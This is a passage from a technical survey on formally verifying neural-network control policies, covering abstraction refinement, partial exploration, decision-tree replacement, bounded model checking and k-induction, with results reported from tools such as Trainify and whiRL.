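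Corina Păsăreanu, a co-author of the Handbook's chapter on this subject, has applied it to systems with neural networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes a car that must stop within 3 seconds of a traffic light turning red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops within 3 seconds after the network outputs "red", which an ordinary model checker can verify. The network's contract is harder, since nobody can formally define which camera images show a red light.

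They therefore group nearby training inputs with the same correct label into regions, and use a solver to prove that the network gives this label to every input in a region. They report results for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose networks take five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and output a turn advisory. From about 2.7 million labelled inputs, they obtained 125 regions in which the network never gives a wrong advisory and 52 in which it never gives certain kinds of wrong advisory. The contract covers only these regions, so the system needs a guard that detects any other input and takes a fail-safe action.

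*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the network and computes the weakest assumption about its outputs under which the rest of the system is safe. The example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a network. Suppose, to simplify, that there are three lanes and the controller moves the aircraft one lane to the right whenever the network outputs "left". A false "left" is harmless in the middle lane but takes an aircraft in the right-hand lane onto the grass. The weakest assumption rules out a false "left" only in the right-hand lane, so a network can satisfy it even if it often makes harmless errors.

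They judge it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies this assumption, because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using a monitor to check the assumption while the aircraft is moving. But the monitor may not have access to the true lane, which the aircraft needs the network to estimate. A monitor that has only the network's outputs must forbid every sequence of outputs that might be dangerous, so it will sometimes stop an aircraft that was safe.

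Contracts can also be probabilistic. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a run satisfies a contract if the assumption fails or the guarantee holds, so a contract can have a high probability because its assumption rarely holds. If ten contracts each hold with probability 0.99, all ten hold with probability at least 0.9, however their failures are correlated. The components must also interpret the data they exchange in the same way. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for checks that uncertainty and relationships in space and time are preserved when data passes from one component to the next. A planner that treats a distance estimate as exact could break a guarantee that it and the component supplying the estimate each satisfy on their own.

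When the learned policy is the controller itself, its contract might be "brake whenever the distance is below 5 metres". Tools for checking such single-decision properties are the most mature, according to Marzari and colleagues, but they cannot verify behaviour over a whole run. That part of the proof has to come from the model of the car and the road.

### Exploring only the states that matter

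Many states of a large model have almost no effect on the answer because runs rarely reach them. Suppose a tool has explored part of a chain, and a run has probability 0.02 of colliding within that part and probability 0.001 of leaving it without a collision. The total probability of a collision is then between 0.02 and 0.021, however many states remain unexplored.

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea into an algorithm for MDPs. Like interval iteration, the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for every state. It simulates a run from the initial state, always taking an action with the highest upper bound. It then goes back along the run, replacing each bound with the average of the bounds of the possible next states. It repeats this until the two bounds at the initial state are close enough.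 Along the way, it finds and merges the groups of states where the agent can circle forever.

They compared the method with PRISM's fastest engine on four standard models. The table gives the largest version of each, with times in seconds. The last two columns differ in how the simulation picks the next state, which is either the one with the widest gap between its bounds or one drawn at random according to the model's probabilities.

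| Model | States | PRISM | Widest gap | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing network addresses | 5,477,150 | 303.8 | 3.89 | 71.5 |
| Wireless network | 5,007,548 | 82.9 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| FireWire connection | 19,213,802 | 245.4 | 7.90 | 9.29 |
| Mars rovers | 26,583,064 | 250.7 | 2.41 | 67.3 |

On average, the algorithm visited about a thousandth of the states. The models suited it well because an optimal policy reaches only hundreds of their states. The last column shows that a low probability can slow the random version down. When Brázdil and colleagues changed one probability in the rover model from 0.9999 to 0.0001, that version took 67 seconds instead of 11, because it hardly ever visited some states it needed. The version that picks the widest gap took between 2 and 3 seconds in both cases.

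The experiments did not involve neural networks, but the method extends to them easily. The action comes from the network instead of the upper bound, and the tool queries the network only in the states the tool visits. At 2.2 milliseconds per state, building a full chain of 50 million states takes about 30 hours, while building a thousandth of it takes under two minutes. The bounds are correct for any network, however irregular.

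How much the method saves depends mostly on the environment. In the collision model, the obstacles wander at random and a run lasts hundreds of steps, so the probability spreads over most arrangements and the tool would have to explore most of them. A strict requirement also limits the saving. To show that a collision has probability at most one in a million, the tool must keep exploring until the probability that a run leaves the explored part is smaller than that.

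Later papers revised and extended this work. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) is a rewrite of the 2014 paper, some of whose proofs concerned slightly different algorithms from the ones it presented. In *Of Cores*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2019) looked for a core, a set of states that a run leaves with only a tiny probability under any policy. A core doesn't depend on the requirement being checked, so an engineer can reuse it for other requirements. In *Playing Games with your PET*, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024) extended their partial-exploration tool to games against an opponent. Klauck's related tool, Modysh, described in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (2022), uses heuristic search and outperformed leading model checkers on very large state spaces.

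### Replacing the network with something simpler

If a network is too irregular for these methods, an engineer can replace it with a simpler policy and check that instead. A common choice is a decision tree, a branching series of tests such as "is x greater than 0?" in which each path ends in an action. A small tree has a small decision diagram. An engineer can also easily see which variables the tree doesn't use, which helps to establish independence or symmetry.

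Azeem and colleagues use decision trees to obtain policies for models that no tool can solve. They use Storm to compute optimal policies for one or two small versions of a model, then fit a tree to the actions chosen in all reachable states. The tree then serves as the policy for much larger versions. Their introductory example is a chain of blocks in which the agent must keep moving towards a goal. The method learns a tree with one test from the version with a single ordinary block, and this tree is optimal for any number of blocks, even 10¹⁵.

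On standard benchmarks, the trees were close to optimal in 13 of 21 cases. One of these was the dining philosophers, a problem in which neighbours at a round table share forks. With 34 philosophers, Storm could not solve the MDP within an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory, but the tree learned from four philosophers reached the goal with probability 1.

The failures can be explained. In a model of stations sharing a network channel, all the stations had to send without a collision. With five stations, the tree succeeded with probability 0.05, against an optimum of 0.70, because it has no tests for stations that were missing from the small versions. In a Pac-Man model, a policy for surviving a few steps was little help in surviving many. At 200 steps, the tree crashed with probability about 1, compared with 0.55 for the best policy. When only a transition probability changed in the rover model,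 the tree's success rate stayed at 0.20 although the optimum rose to 0.67, because the tree tests the state and not the probabilities.

These trees imitate optimal policies from a model checker, but an engineer can fit a tree to a trained network in the same way, by recording the network's actions in many states. The model checker then checks only the tree, and its result applies to the network only if both choose the same action in every state that the tree's policy can reach. Close agreement is not enough, as the taxi network with 98.4% optimal choices showed. Confirming full agreement takes one query per state, about as much work as building the network's chain directly. Replacing the network with a tree therefore makes most sense if the engineer also runs the tree on the real machine instead of the network.

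For policies with memory, the replacement is a finite controller, such as the one with four memory values that counts the grid robot's moves. Chakraborty and colleagues query a planning program for its action after various histories of observations, construct a controller that matches those actions, and check it with Storm. If the controller fails, Storm returns runs that violate the property. The method then finds a point where the controller and the planner choose different actions, corrects the controller there, and checks it again.

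The planner has no guarantee of its own and needs none, because Storm checks the finished controller and the engineer installs only that. Chakraborty and colleagues contrast this with black-box checking, in which a program learns a model of an existing system. A positive verdict on the model is then not enough, because someone must also show that the model matches the system. An engineer who extracts a controller from a recurrent network but keeps running the network must likewise show that the two match. Chakraborty and colleagues also point out that existing extraction methods for recurrent networks provide no formal guarantees.

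| Remedy | What it assumes | Does this hold for a neural policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | The model and the policy have repeated structure | Often not for the policy; the answer stays correct, but the diagram may be huge |
| Partial-order reduction | Some actions are independent, and their order is open | Not if one network reads the whole state and makes every choice |
| Symmetry reduction | Model, formula and policy treat identical parts alike | Not by default; sorting the inputs enforces it |
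| Bisimulation | Merged states behave alike under the policy | Not guaranteed if merged in the MDP; always if merged in the finished chain |
| Compositional reasoning | The network satisfies a contract | Provable for limited regions of inputs; elsewhere a monitor has to enforce it |
| Partial exploration | Runs rarely leave a small set of states | Depends mostly on the environment; the bounds are correct either way |
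| Tree or finite controller | A simple policy performs well enough | Often, but the verdict covers only the replacement |

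## Grouping states by abstraction and refining the groups

Bisimulation merges states only if they behave identically, and a trained network often makes similar states behave differently. Abstraction, the subject of the Handbook's chapter 13, can group states even if they behave differently. The abstract model has a transition from one group to another if some state in the first can move to a state in the second. It therefore includes every run of the original model, along with extra runs that combine moves from different states in a group.

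### False alarms and how to remove them

Suppose a vehicle is on a straight track with a wall at 30 metres, and its position is a whole number. At each step, a network either drives 8 metres forward or brakes, which leaves the vehicle where it is. The network drives at positions 0 to 15 and brakes at 16 to 24. Because of a fault in training, it drives again from 25 onwards. Four groups cover the track:

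- A: positions 0 to 9, where the vehicle may start;
- B: positions 10 to 19;
- C: positions 20 to 29;
- D: 30 and beyond, a collision.

A has a link to B because the vehicle can move from 7 to 15, and B has a link to C because it can move from 15 to 23. C has a link to D because the network would drive from 25 to 33. So the abstract model contains a run A, B, C, D that ends in a collision. But a real vehicle that starts at 7 stops at 23, and no vehicle that starts in A ever reaches 25, so the collision is a false alarm.

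But if no abstract run reaches D, then no real run does, because the abstract model includes all the real runs. The same reasoning works for any requirement that every run must meet, but not for a claim that some good run exists, since that run may exist only in the abstract model.

In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg, Jha, Lu and Veith published a procedure for removing false alarms, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

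1. Build the abstract model from the current groups.
2. Check the requirement. If it holds, stop, because the original model satisfies it too.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample and try to replay it in the original model.
4. If the replay succeeds, stop and report a real violation.
5. If it fails, split the group where it failed and return to step 1.

In the example, the replay fails at position 23, but the link to D comes from position 25. Splitting C between these positions gives one group for 20 to 24 and another for 25 to 29. The vehicle brakes everywhere in the lower group. It can reach at most 23 from B, so it never enters the upper group, and the abstraction with five groups is enough to prove it safe. If the network also drove at 16 and 17, the replay would succeed with the run 9, 17, 25, 33.

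The choice of split affects how many rounds the loop needs. If a tool had picked 28 as its example of a position that leads to D and split C there, 25 would have stayed in the same group as 23, and the false alarm would have returned. The loop must end because there are finitely many states, but in the worst case every group has shrunk to a single state by then, and the abstraction no longer reduces the number of states.

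Abstraction also causes false alarms about progress. The vehicle can move from 0 to 8, so A has a link to itself. An abstract run can therefore stay in A forever, although a real vehicle leaves A within two steps. Splitting A at 8 removes the loop.

### Asking a solver which groups the network can link

A track with 30 positions can be checked without abstraction. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies abstraction to planning problems, most of which have too many states to list. The variables in these problems are whole numbers within fixed limits, and an action may have several possible outcomes, with no probabilities attached.

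Policy predicate abstraction groups states using predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the variables. States that agree on every predicate belong to the same group, so m predicates can define up to 2ᵐ groups. The tool starts from the groups that contain starting states and works outwards. For each possible link from one group to another, it uses a constraint solver to check whether the first group contains a state in which the network chooses an action that leads to the second.

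One of their examples has two variables, x and y, each from 0 to 5, the predicate x ≥ y, and an action that subtracts 1 from x. The action can lead from the group x ≥ y to the group x < y, for instance when both variables are 1. If a network takes the action only when x is greater than y, x is still at least y after the subtraction. The solver then finds no state in the first group from which the network's action leads to the second, so the tool leaves out the link.

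Each query must describe the whole network, and every neuron adds a case distinction to it. With a general-purpose solver, the method almost never finished. Vinzent and colleagues made it practical by first letting the variables take fractional values, so that they could use a solver specialised in neural networks. If no fractional solution exists, no whole-number solution does either. If the solver returns x = 2.5 when x must be a whole number, the tool runs it again, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3.

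The tests used networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In Blocksworld, where a policy stacks blocks and must not put too many on the table, the tool proved the policies safe from every starting state. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 starting groups safe. It failed on Racetrack, a driving game, where it proved nothing safe until every group was a single state. Listing the states took less than a second for Racetrack, but exhausted the 4 gigabytes of memory on all the other problems.

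The running time was lowest for a medium number of predicates. With few predicates, the groups are large and each query is slow because it covers a wide range of network inputs, while with many predicates the number of groups explodes. Abstracting the environment together with the network sometimes took less time than abstracting the environment alone, because the network's choices made many groups unreachable.

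In this model, a run stops if the network picks an unavailable action, so a "safe" verdict may mean little for a network that often does this. Vinzent and colleagues report that their networks mostly picked available actions.

### Choosing the predicates automatically

In 2022 people still had to supply the predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) criticises the effort this takes. By then *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) had used the refinement loop to supply them automatically, starting from none.

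The tool replays a counterexample in two stages. It first ignores the network and looks for a starting state from which the environment allows the same sequence of actions. If there is none, the tool adds predicates that describe what blocks the sequence. If there is one, the tool queries the network in each state along the way. In the vehicle example, driving three times from 7 gives the run 7, 15, 23, 31, but the network brakes at 23. The tool then adds a predicate that separates 23 from a state in the same group where the network does drive, such as 25. This takes much less computation than an exact replay, which would need a single query containing a copy of the network for every step.

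The tool proved 14 of 27 networks safe and 6 unsafe, and ran out of time or memory on the other 7. Proofs took from 9 seconds to just under the 12-hour time limit. Network size greatly affected proof time. For one version of a four-block problem, the proof took 10 minutes with 32 neurons per layer and 7 hours with 64. The general model checker nuXmv, given the same networks as constraints, found violations in all six unsafe networks, sometimes much faster than the tool, but didn't prove any network safe.

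The two hardest proofs used 123 and 128 predicates. In theory, either set allows more than 10³⁷ groups, but most combinations are contradictory (x cannot be both at least 5 and below 3) or unreachable under the policy.

### Adding probabilities

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to actions with random outcomes. A counterexample is now a set of abstract runs whose total probability exceeds the limit, and its replay can fail even when every run is real. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and two abstract runs to failure have probability 0.3 each. If one is possible only from one starting state and the other only from another, no single starting state has a failure probability of 0.6. The tool then splits the starting group.

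The tool tightens the upper and lower bounds on the highest probability of failure over all starting states until they are at most 0.05 apart. It did this for 16 of 32 networks within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. The highest probability of failure is at least 0.95 for ten of the 16 and between 0.17 and 0.41 for the other six. For ten of the unfinished networks, the tool established only that it was between 0.1 and 1.

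Every network in the test fails with probability at least 0.1, so the results don't show whether the tool could prove a limit such as 0.01 for a good policy. When a filter restricted the network to available actions, as is common in practice, the tool finished on only 4 of 13 networks, all of which fail almost every time.

Of the five general probabilistic model checkers, which received the network written out in their own modelling languages, only Storm solved a case. It solved one in 180 seconds, while the new tool took less than 80. Vinzent and colleagues did not compare their tool with COOL-MC's approach of querying the network from outside. Storm's one success suggests that this approach might work for at least some of these policies, because their reachable states fit in memory.

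### Continuous states and random policies

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles states made of real numbers and networks that output a probability for each action. It groups the states into polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. The simplest are rectangles, and octagons add diagonal sides.

For each polyhedron, the tool uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the lowest and highest score that the network gives each action anywhere inside it. The tool then converts these bounds to a range of probabilities for each action. If the score for braking is between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating is always 0, the probability of braking is between e/(e + 1) and e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.73 and 0.88. If the range is wider than a chosen threshold, the tool samples 1,000 points and splits the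 polyhedron with the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones.

A second optimisation encloses all the states that an action can lead to. Repeating both calculations for k steps gives an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. An extended version of PRISM then computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps.

The bound can be far too high. In one test problem, the agent has to hit a bouncing ball to keep it moving. For a wide range of starting states, the bound on the probability of failure over 20 steps was 0.63 with rectangles and 0 with octagons, so the 0.63 came entirely from the abstraction.

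| Problem | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, narrow start | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Bouncing ball, wide start | 20 | 0 | 0.63 | 30 to 111 |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 | 29 to 176 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 69 to 71 |

The cruise control bounds are all for the same network and seven steps. They differ in the shape of the polyhedra, the threshold, and whether the tool merges a polyhedron into an earlier one that contains it. Merging saves time but loosens the bound. Polyhedra with sides chosen to follow the network's decision boundary did worse than octagons, perhaps because they covered larger areas that overlapped the unsafe region.

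These were typically the largest numbers of steps the tool could handle in three hours. The bounds do not cover a collision at step 8. Calculating more steps also tends to loosen the bounds, because each enclosure is computed from the previous one, including its extra states. Marzari and colleagues describe the same problem in non-probabilistic methods that enclose the reachable states of a network and its environment.

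### Training the network on the groups

The methods above have trouble with groups in which the network takes different actions. Jin and colleagues avoid such groups by training the network on groups of states from the start. Their tool, Trainify, divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the lower and upper limits of each variable in the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore takes the same action everywhere in the box.

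This makes the abstract model easy to build. The tool queries the network once for each box, encloses all the states that the action can lead to, and adds a link to every box that the enclosure overlaps. The network can be any type or size. If a requirement fails, the tool splits the boxes where it fails and trains again.

Trainify doesn't replay counterexamples, because a box gives no exact starting state. It may therefore split boxes over false alarms, which adds rounds of training. To limit the number of boxes, it splits only along the variables that the requirement mentions. For the car in the valley, the requirement "eventually reach the hilltop" mentions only position, so refinement doesn't narrow the velocity intervals, even if they are too wide at the start.

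Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes a set containing all the reachable states. Where two times appear, the first is for a small network and the second for a large one.

| Task | Requirement | Trainify check (s) | Verisig check of the ordinary network (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the valley | Reach the hilltop | 26.8; 29.1 | 45.5; 3,709 |
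| | Be fast enough at a certain point | 5.9; 7.1 | not supported |
| Pendulum | Stay within 90° of upright | 1.2 | not supported |
| Pole on a cart | Stay in range for n steps | 3,266 | not supported |
| B1 (nonlinear system) | Reach the target | 89.0; 66 | 4.6; 28.2 |
| | Stay in the safe region | 5.3; 3.8 | 4.6; 28.2 |
| B2 (nonlinear system) | Reach the target | 1.2; 1.3 | no verdict |
| | Stay safe until the target | 1.3; 1.7 | not supported |
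| Tora (cart on a spring) | Stay in range for n steps | 1,132; 1,242 | 1,271; 6,829 |

Trainify's networks passed all 16 checks. Verisig verified 8 of the 16 for the ordinary networks and could not express 6 of the other 8, so the count partly reflects the tool's limits. In simulation, however, some ordinary networks violated their requirements in B2 and the pole task. The rewards were similar under both kinds of training.

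The slowest checks were for the cart-pole and Tora, the two tasks with four variables instead of two. Both tasks also have step-limited requirements, so the number of variables may not be the only reason their checks were slow.

The proof depends on each enclosure containing every possible next state. Trainify computes each enclosure's limits with SciPy, a general numerical library whose optimisers don't always find the true maximum. In one example, the paper gives 0.0165 as the highest next velocity for a box with positions from 0 to 0.2, velocities from 0 to 0.02 and a force of 0.001. But by the paper's equation, a car at position 0.2 with velocity 0.02 has a next velocity of about 0.0189. This may be only a slip in the text, but an enclosure that left out such a state could hide a real violation.

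### Allowing every action that occurs in a group

COOL-MC groups the values of one variable, such as the taxi's fuel level. Suppose a sensor cannot tell levels 8, 9 and 10 apart. Gross and colleagues query the network at all three levels and allow every action it chooses at any of them:

τ(q, i) = ⋃ₖ π(q, k), where k ranges over the group that contains i.

Here i is the fuel level, q is the rest of the state, and π is the trained policy. The result τ is a permissive policy, which can allow several actions in one state. The model is then an MDP again, and Storm computes the lowest and highest probability over all ways of choosing among the allowed actions.

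Suppose that in the safe-or-risk example a network plays *safe* at levels 8 and 9 and *risk* at level 10. The permissive policy allows both actions at all three levels, and its probability of failure is between 0 and 0.5. This range contains the failure probability of the original network, with or without a faulty sensor that confuses only these levels. In the taxi experiments, the two bounds moved closer together as Gross and colleagues grouped fewer levels.

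This kind of abstraction can show how much a policy depends on precise information. It does not help with state explosion, because Storm still lists every fuel level as a separate state, and the extra actions can make more states reachable.

### What each method needs

| Method | Supplied by hand, besides the requirement | Networks accepted | Growth in the number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy predicate abstraction | Model with whole-number variables | Feed-forward with ReLU neurons | Up to 2ᵐ for m predicates |
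| Polyhedra (Bacci and Parker) | Equations of motion, polyhedron shape, threshold, number of steps | Feed-forward with ReLU neurons | With the number of variables, the number of steps and the precision |
| Trainify | Equations of motion, initial box size | Any type, if trained on the boxes | Exponential in the number of variables |
| COOL-MC's permissive policies | PRISM model, values to group | Any type | No reduction in states |

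A ReLU neuron outputs 0 if its input is negative and the input itself otherwise. This design is common, but it excludes networks with memory.

None of these methods avoids exponential growth as the number of variables increases. With ten intervals per variable, Trainify begins with 100 boxes for two variables, 10,000 for four and a trillion for the robot arm with twelve. Splitting one box in half along every variable would produce 4, 16 or 4,096 smaller ones. Octagons also become more complicated, with up to 8 sides in two dimensions and 288 in twelve. Predicates have an advantage if the requirement doesn't depend on some of the variables, because those variables don't need predicates. In Blocksworld, the proofs succeeded without any predicates about costs, however many values the costs could take.

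Trainify cannot be used on a network that is already trained. For such a network, policy predicate abstraction suits puzzles and schedules with whole-number variables, and polyhedra suit small physical systems over a few steps. An engineer who can still choose how to train the network may find Trainify the easiest to scale to large networks, but the finished system must then use the same boxes as the proof.

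### Learned models with error bounds

All four methods need a model of the environment. An engineer who has only a simulator or recorded data can learn the groups too. One network, the encoder, assigns each observation to one of a finite number of latent states. Training also estimates the probabilities of moving between latent states, and a model checker can then check the resulting model. Delgrange reports that researchers can measure the abstraction error of models learned this way.

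Suppose that a learned model labels failures correctly and that, in every state, its probability of any event at the next step is within ε of the true one. Let a failure at step t count as γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. The discounted probability of failure in the model then differs from the true one by at most γε / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 per step gives a useful bound of about 0.01, but an error of 0.01 per step gives a worthless bound of 0.99. Without discounting (γ = 1), the formula gives no bound.

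The error is hard to measure in every state of a large environment because it can only be estimated from the states in the data. According to Delgrange, current estimates are conservative and often assume that the distribution of the data stays fixed or that the agent has explored the whole state space. If the error is an average over the data, a state that appears once in 10,000 steps adds at most 0.0001 to it, even if the model is completely wrong there. But a later policy may pass through that state on every run.

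Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut that the model predicts to be safe, but the data contain no forklifts there. He proposes that the agent update its error estimates as it collects data and treat such a route as uncertified until it has done so. The paper is a research agenda and has no experiments.

An average error also gives a weaker guarantee than the abstractions above, which include every behaviour of the model. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) shows how a learned model can give the stronger guarantee. It trains a network to approximate nonlinear equations of motion, then uses a solver to check the approximation over the whole region of interest. If the check fails, the counterexample becomes new training data. If it succeeds, the network is a sound abstraction. The method works only when the equations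 are already known.

Delgrange also proposes having a language model write a PRISM program for an unfamiliar environment and revise it using a model checker's counterexamples. Someone would still have to compare the program with the environment.

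## Proving properties by unrolling the network and its environment

Abstraction still needs a list of groups, but an engineer can avoid lists by writing k steps of the network and its environment as one set of constraints. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the constraints and include a failure. Chapters 10 and 11 of the Handbook cover this technique for circuits and programs. For a learned policy, the constraints also contain the network's weights.

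### Searching k steps at once

This search is bounded model checking. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, give the query for a neural policy:

∃x₁, …, xₖ: I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

Here I(x) means that x is an initial state, T(x, x′) that the system can move from x to x′ in one step, and B(x) that x is a bad state. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". T covers both the network's choice of action and the environment's reaction. If the solver finds a solution, the states x₁ to xₖ are a run that reaches a bad state. If there is no solution, every run is safe for its first k states, but a run may still reach a bad state at the next step.

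Often nobody can say exactly how the environment will react. In those cases, Eliyahu and colleagues let T include some impossible reactions, so a violation may be a false alarm, as with abstraction. The query also has no probabilities, so a failure that needs a one-in-a-billion coincidence counts as a violation just as a daily failure does.

### Two conditions that cover runs of any length

Bounded model checking can't show that a policy is safe forever. A method called k-induction can, if two conditions hold:

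1. No run that starts in an initial state reaches a bad state within its first k states.
2. No sequence of k good states, starting anywhere, can lead to a bad state in the next step.

If both conditions hold, no run can fail. By the first condition, the first bad state of a failing run would come after at least k good ones, and the second condition rules that out.

A network with two ReLU units, small enough to check by hand, controls the water level x in a tank that overflows if x exceeds 10 metres. The units are h₁ = ReLU(6 − x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 8), and at each step the pump adds 2h₁ − h₂ metres of water, or removes water if this is negative. Rain and consumption change the level by a further d, which can be anything from −1 to 1, so the next level is x′ = x + 2h₁ − h₂ + d. The level starts between 4 and 8.

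A unit is "on" if its input is positive and "off" otherwise. With two units there are four combinations:

| h₁ | h₂ | Level x | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | below 6 | 12 − x + d |
| off | off | 6 to 8 | x + d |
| off | on | above 8 | 8 + d |
| on | on | impossible | – |

With k = 1, the second condition fails. A level of 1 is good, but the network then adds 10 metres and the tank overflows. This doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because the level may never fall to 1.

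With k = 2, both conditions hold. The first holds because a starting level between 4 and 8 gives a next level of at most 9. For the second, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are good. Only the first row of the table can give more than 9, and it gives more than 10 only if x₂ is below 3. Every row gives a next level of at least 5, so x₂ is at least 5 and x₃ cannot be above 10. The tank therefore never overflows.

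A larger k makes the second condition easier to meet, because it rules out more of the states that no run reaches. But no k is large enough if the system can circle among unreachable good states for any number of steps before reaching a bad one.

The method also works for requirements that something keeps happening, such as "the controller eventually lowers its rate". Amir and colleagues ask the solver for a sequence of k consecutive states, starting from any state, in which the event does not happen. If no such sequence exists, the event happens at least once in every k steps.

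### Why the cost depends on the network

The water level is a real number, so the tank has infinitely many states, but this made the check no harder. The check needed most of its computation for the ReLU units, each of which can be on or off. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly find a solution or show that none exists. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) notes that deciding whether a network has an input in one region with an output in another is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

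Unrolling adds a copy of the network for each step. If each unit can be active or inactive, a network with 64 units has about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations of unit states. At k = 5 steps, the query contains 320 units and has about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations.

Solvers avoid trying most combinations by first computing bounds on each unit's input. If the tank's level x is between 0 and 5, then 6 − x is positive and x − 8 is negative, so h₁ is on and h₂ is off, which leaves only one combination. For levels from 0 to 10, the bounds don't determine whether either unit is on. The solver then splits the problem into one case with h₁ on and one with h₁ off, recomputes the bounds in each, and drops any case that can't contain a violation. This is called branch and bound.

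Modern solvers also reuse information from dropped cases. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) turns each dropped case into an inequality that applies everywhere in the search. In the tank, let z₁ and z₂ each be 1 if its unit is on and 0 if it is off. Since the two units can't both be on, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1, which tightens the bounds even in cases where the solver has not yet split on either unit.

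Queries about a narrow range of inputs are therefore much easier than queries about a wide one. This is a disadvantage for k-induction, because its second condition starts from any good state, not just the initial ones.

### Three controllers for computer systems

Eliyahu and colleagues built bounded model checking for policies into a tool called whiRL. It joins k copies of the network into one larger network and passes this to Marabou, a solver for neural networks. Amir and colleagues added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. The two papers test the same three controllers:

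- Aurora decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet. Its network takes three statistics about each of the last ten rate decisions and has 48 ReLU units.
- Pensieve picks the resolution of the next few seconds of a streamed video.
- DeepRM decides which waiting job a computing cluster starts next.

With 30 continuous inputs, Aurora has far too many states to list. In the table, "good conditions" for Aurora means minimal delay and no lost data. "Heavy loss" means the computer sends data at least twice as fast as it arrives.

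| Controller and requirement | Eliyahu and colleagues | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora: in good conditions, eventually change the rate | No violation up to k = 10; seconds | – |
| Aurora: in good conditions, eventually raise the rate | Violated at k = 2; seconds | Proved at k = 2; seconds |
| Aurora: under heavy loss, lower the rate at once | Violated at k = 1; seconds | – |
| Aurora: under heavy loss, eventually lower the rate | No violation up to k = 8; hours | Proved at k = 5; 4.5 hours |
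| Pensieve: when downloads are fast, leave the lowest resolution | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 | – |
| Pensieve: when downloads are slow, avoid high resolution | No violation up to k = 8; about an hour | Proved at k = 1; 20 minutes |
| DeepRM: when the cluster is full, wait | Violated at k = 1; seconds | Proved that it never waits; seconds |

In the fourth row, the search took seconds up to k = 3, minutes up to k = 6 and hours up to k = 8. At k = 9, with 432 ReLU units in the query, it had not finished after 24 hours. Finding no violation in eight steps does not rule out one at the ninth, whereas the induction proof at k = 5 means that under persistent heavy loss Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive steps.

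The results on the second requirement contradict each other. Eliyahu and colleagues found a run in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate in good conditions until it reaches the minimum and stays there. Amir and colleagues proved that this can't happen and don't explain the difference. Most likely, they checked a differently trained network. When they trained several copies of Aurora on the same data to about the same reward, the copies made different mistakes under heavy loss. A proof holds for one set of weights, so an engineer who retrains a network has to prove its properties again.

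For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues did more than find single violations. They let the inputs that describe how busy the cluster is take any possible value, and proved that if all waiting jobs are identical, the network scores starting the second job in the queue higher than waiting. It therefore selects a job to start even when the cluster has no room. A tester who saw one such decision might have taken it for a rare error.

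The Pensieve proof shows only that the network never picks the highest resolution, and it assumes that every download takes between 4 and 15 seconds.

Neither paper checked the systems exactly as published. Marabou could not handle Aurora's original type of neuron, so Eliyahu and colleagues substituted ReLU units and retrained Aurora. They also made the other two policies deterministic. Some of the real systems have handwritten rules that override the network's bad outputs, and those rules might prevent the violations.

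Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora after each of seven training episodes and found that more training did not fix its faults. It met two of the four requirements from the first episode on, and never met the other two. They suspect that the reward is the cause, because it penalises some mistakes much more heavily than others. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, therefore use the solver to adjust the reward during training. If the output should always be above 0 and the solver can only prove that it is above −5, the gap is 5, and a larger gap leads to larger penalties. Training continues until the solver proves every requirement. Yang and colleagues report better results than Trainify on six control tasks.

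### The reach of network verifiers in 2026

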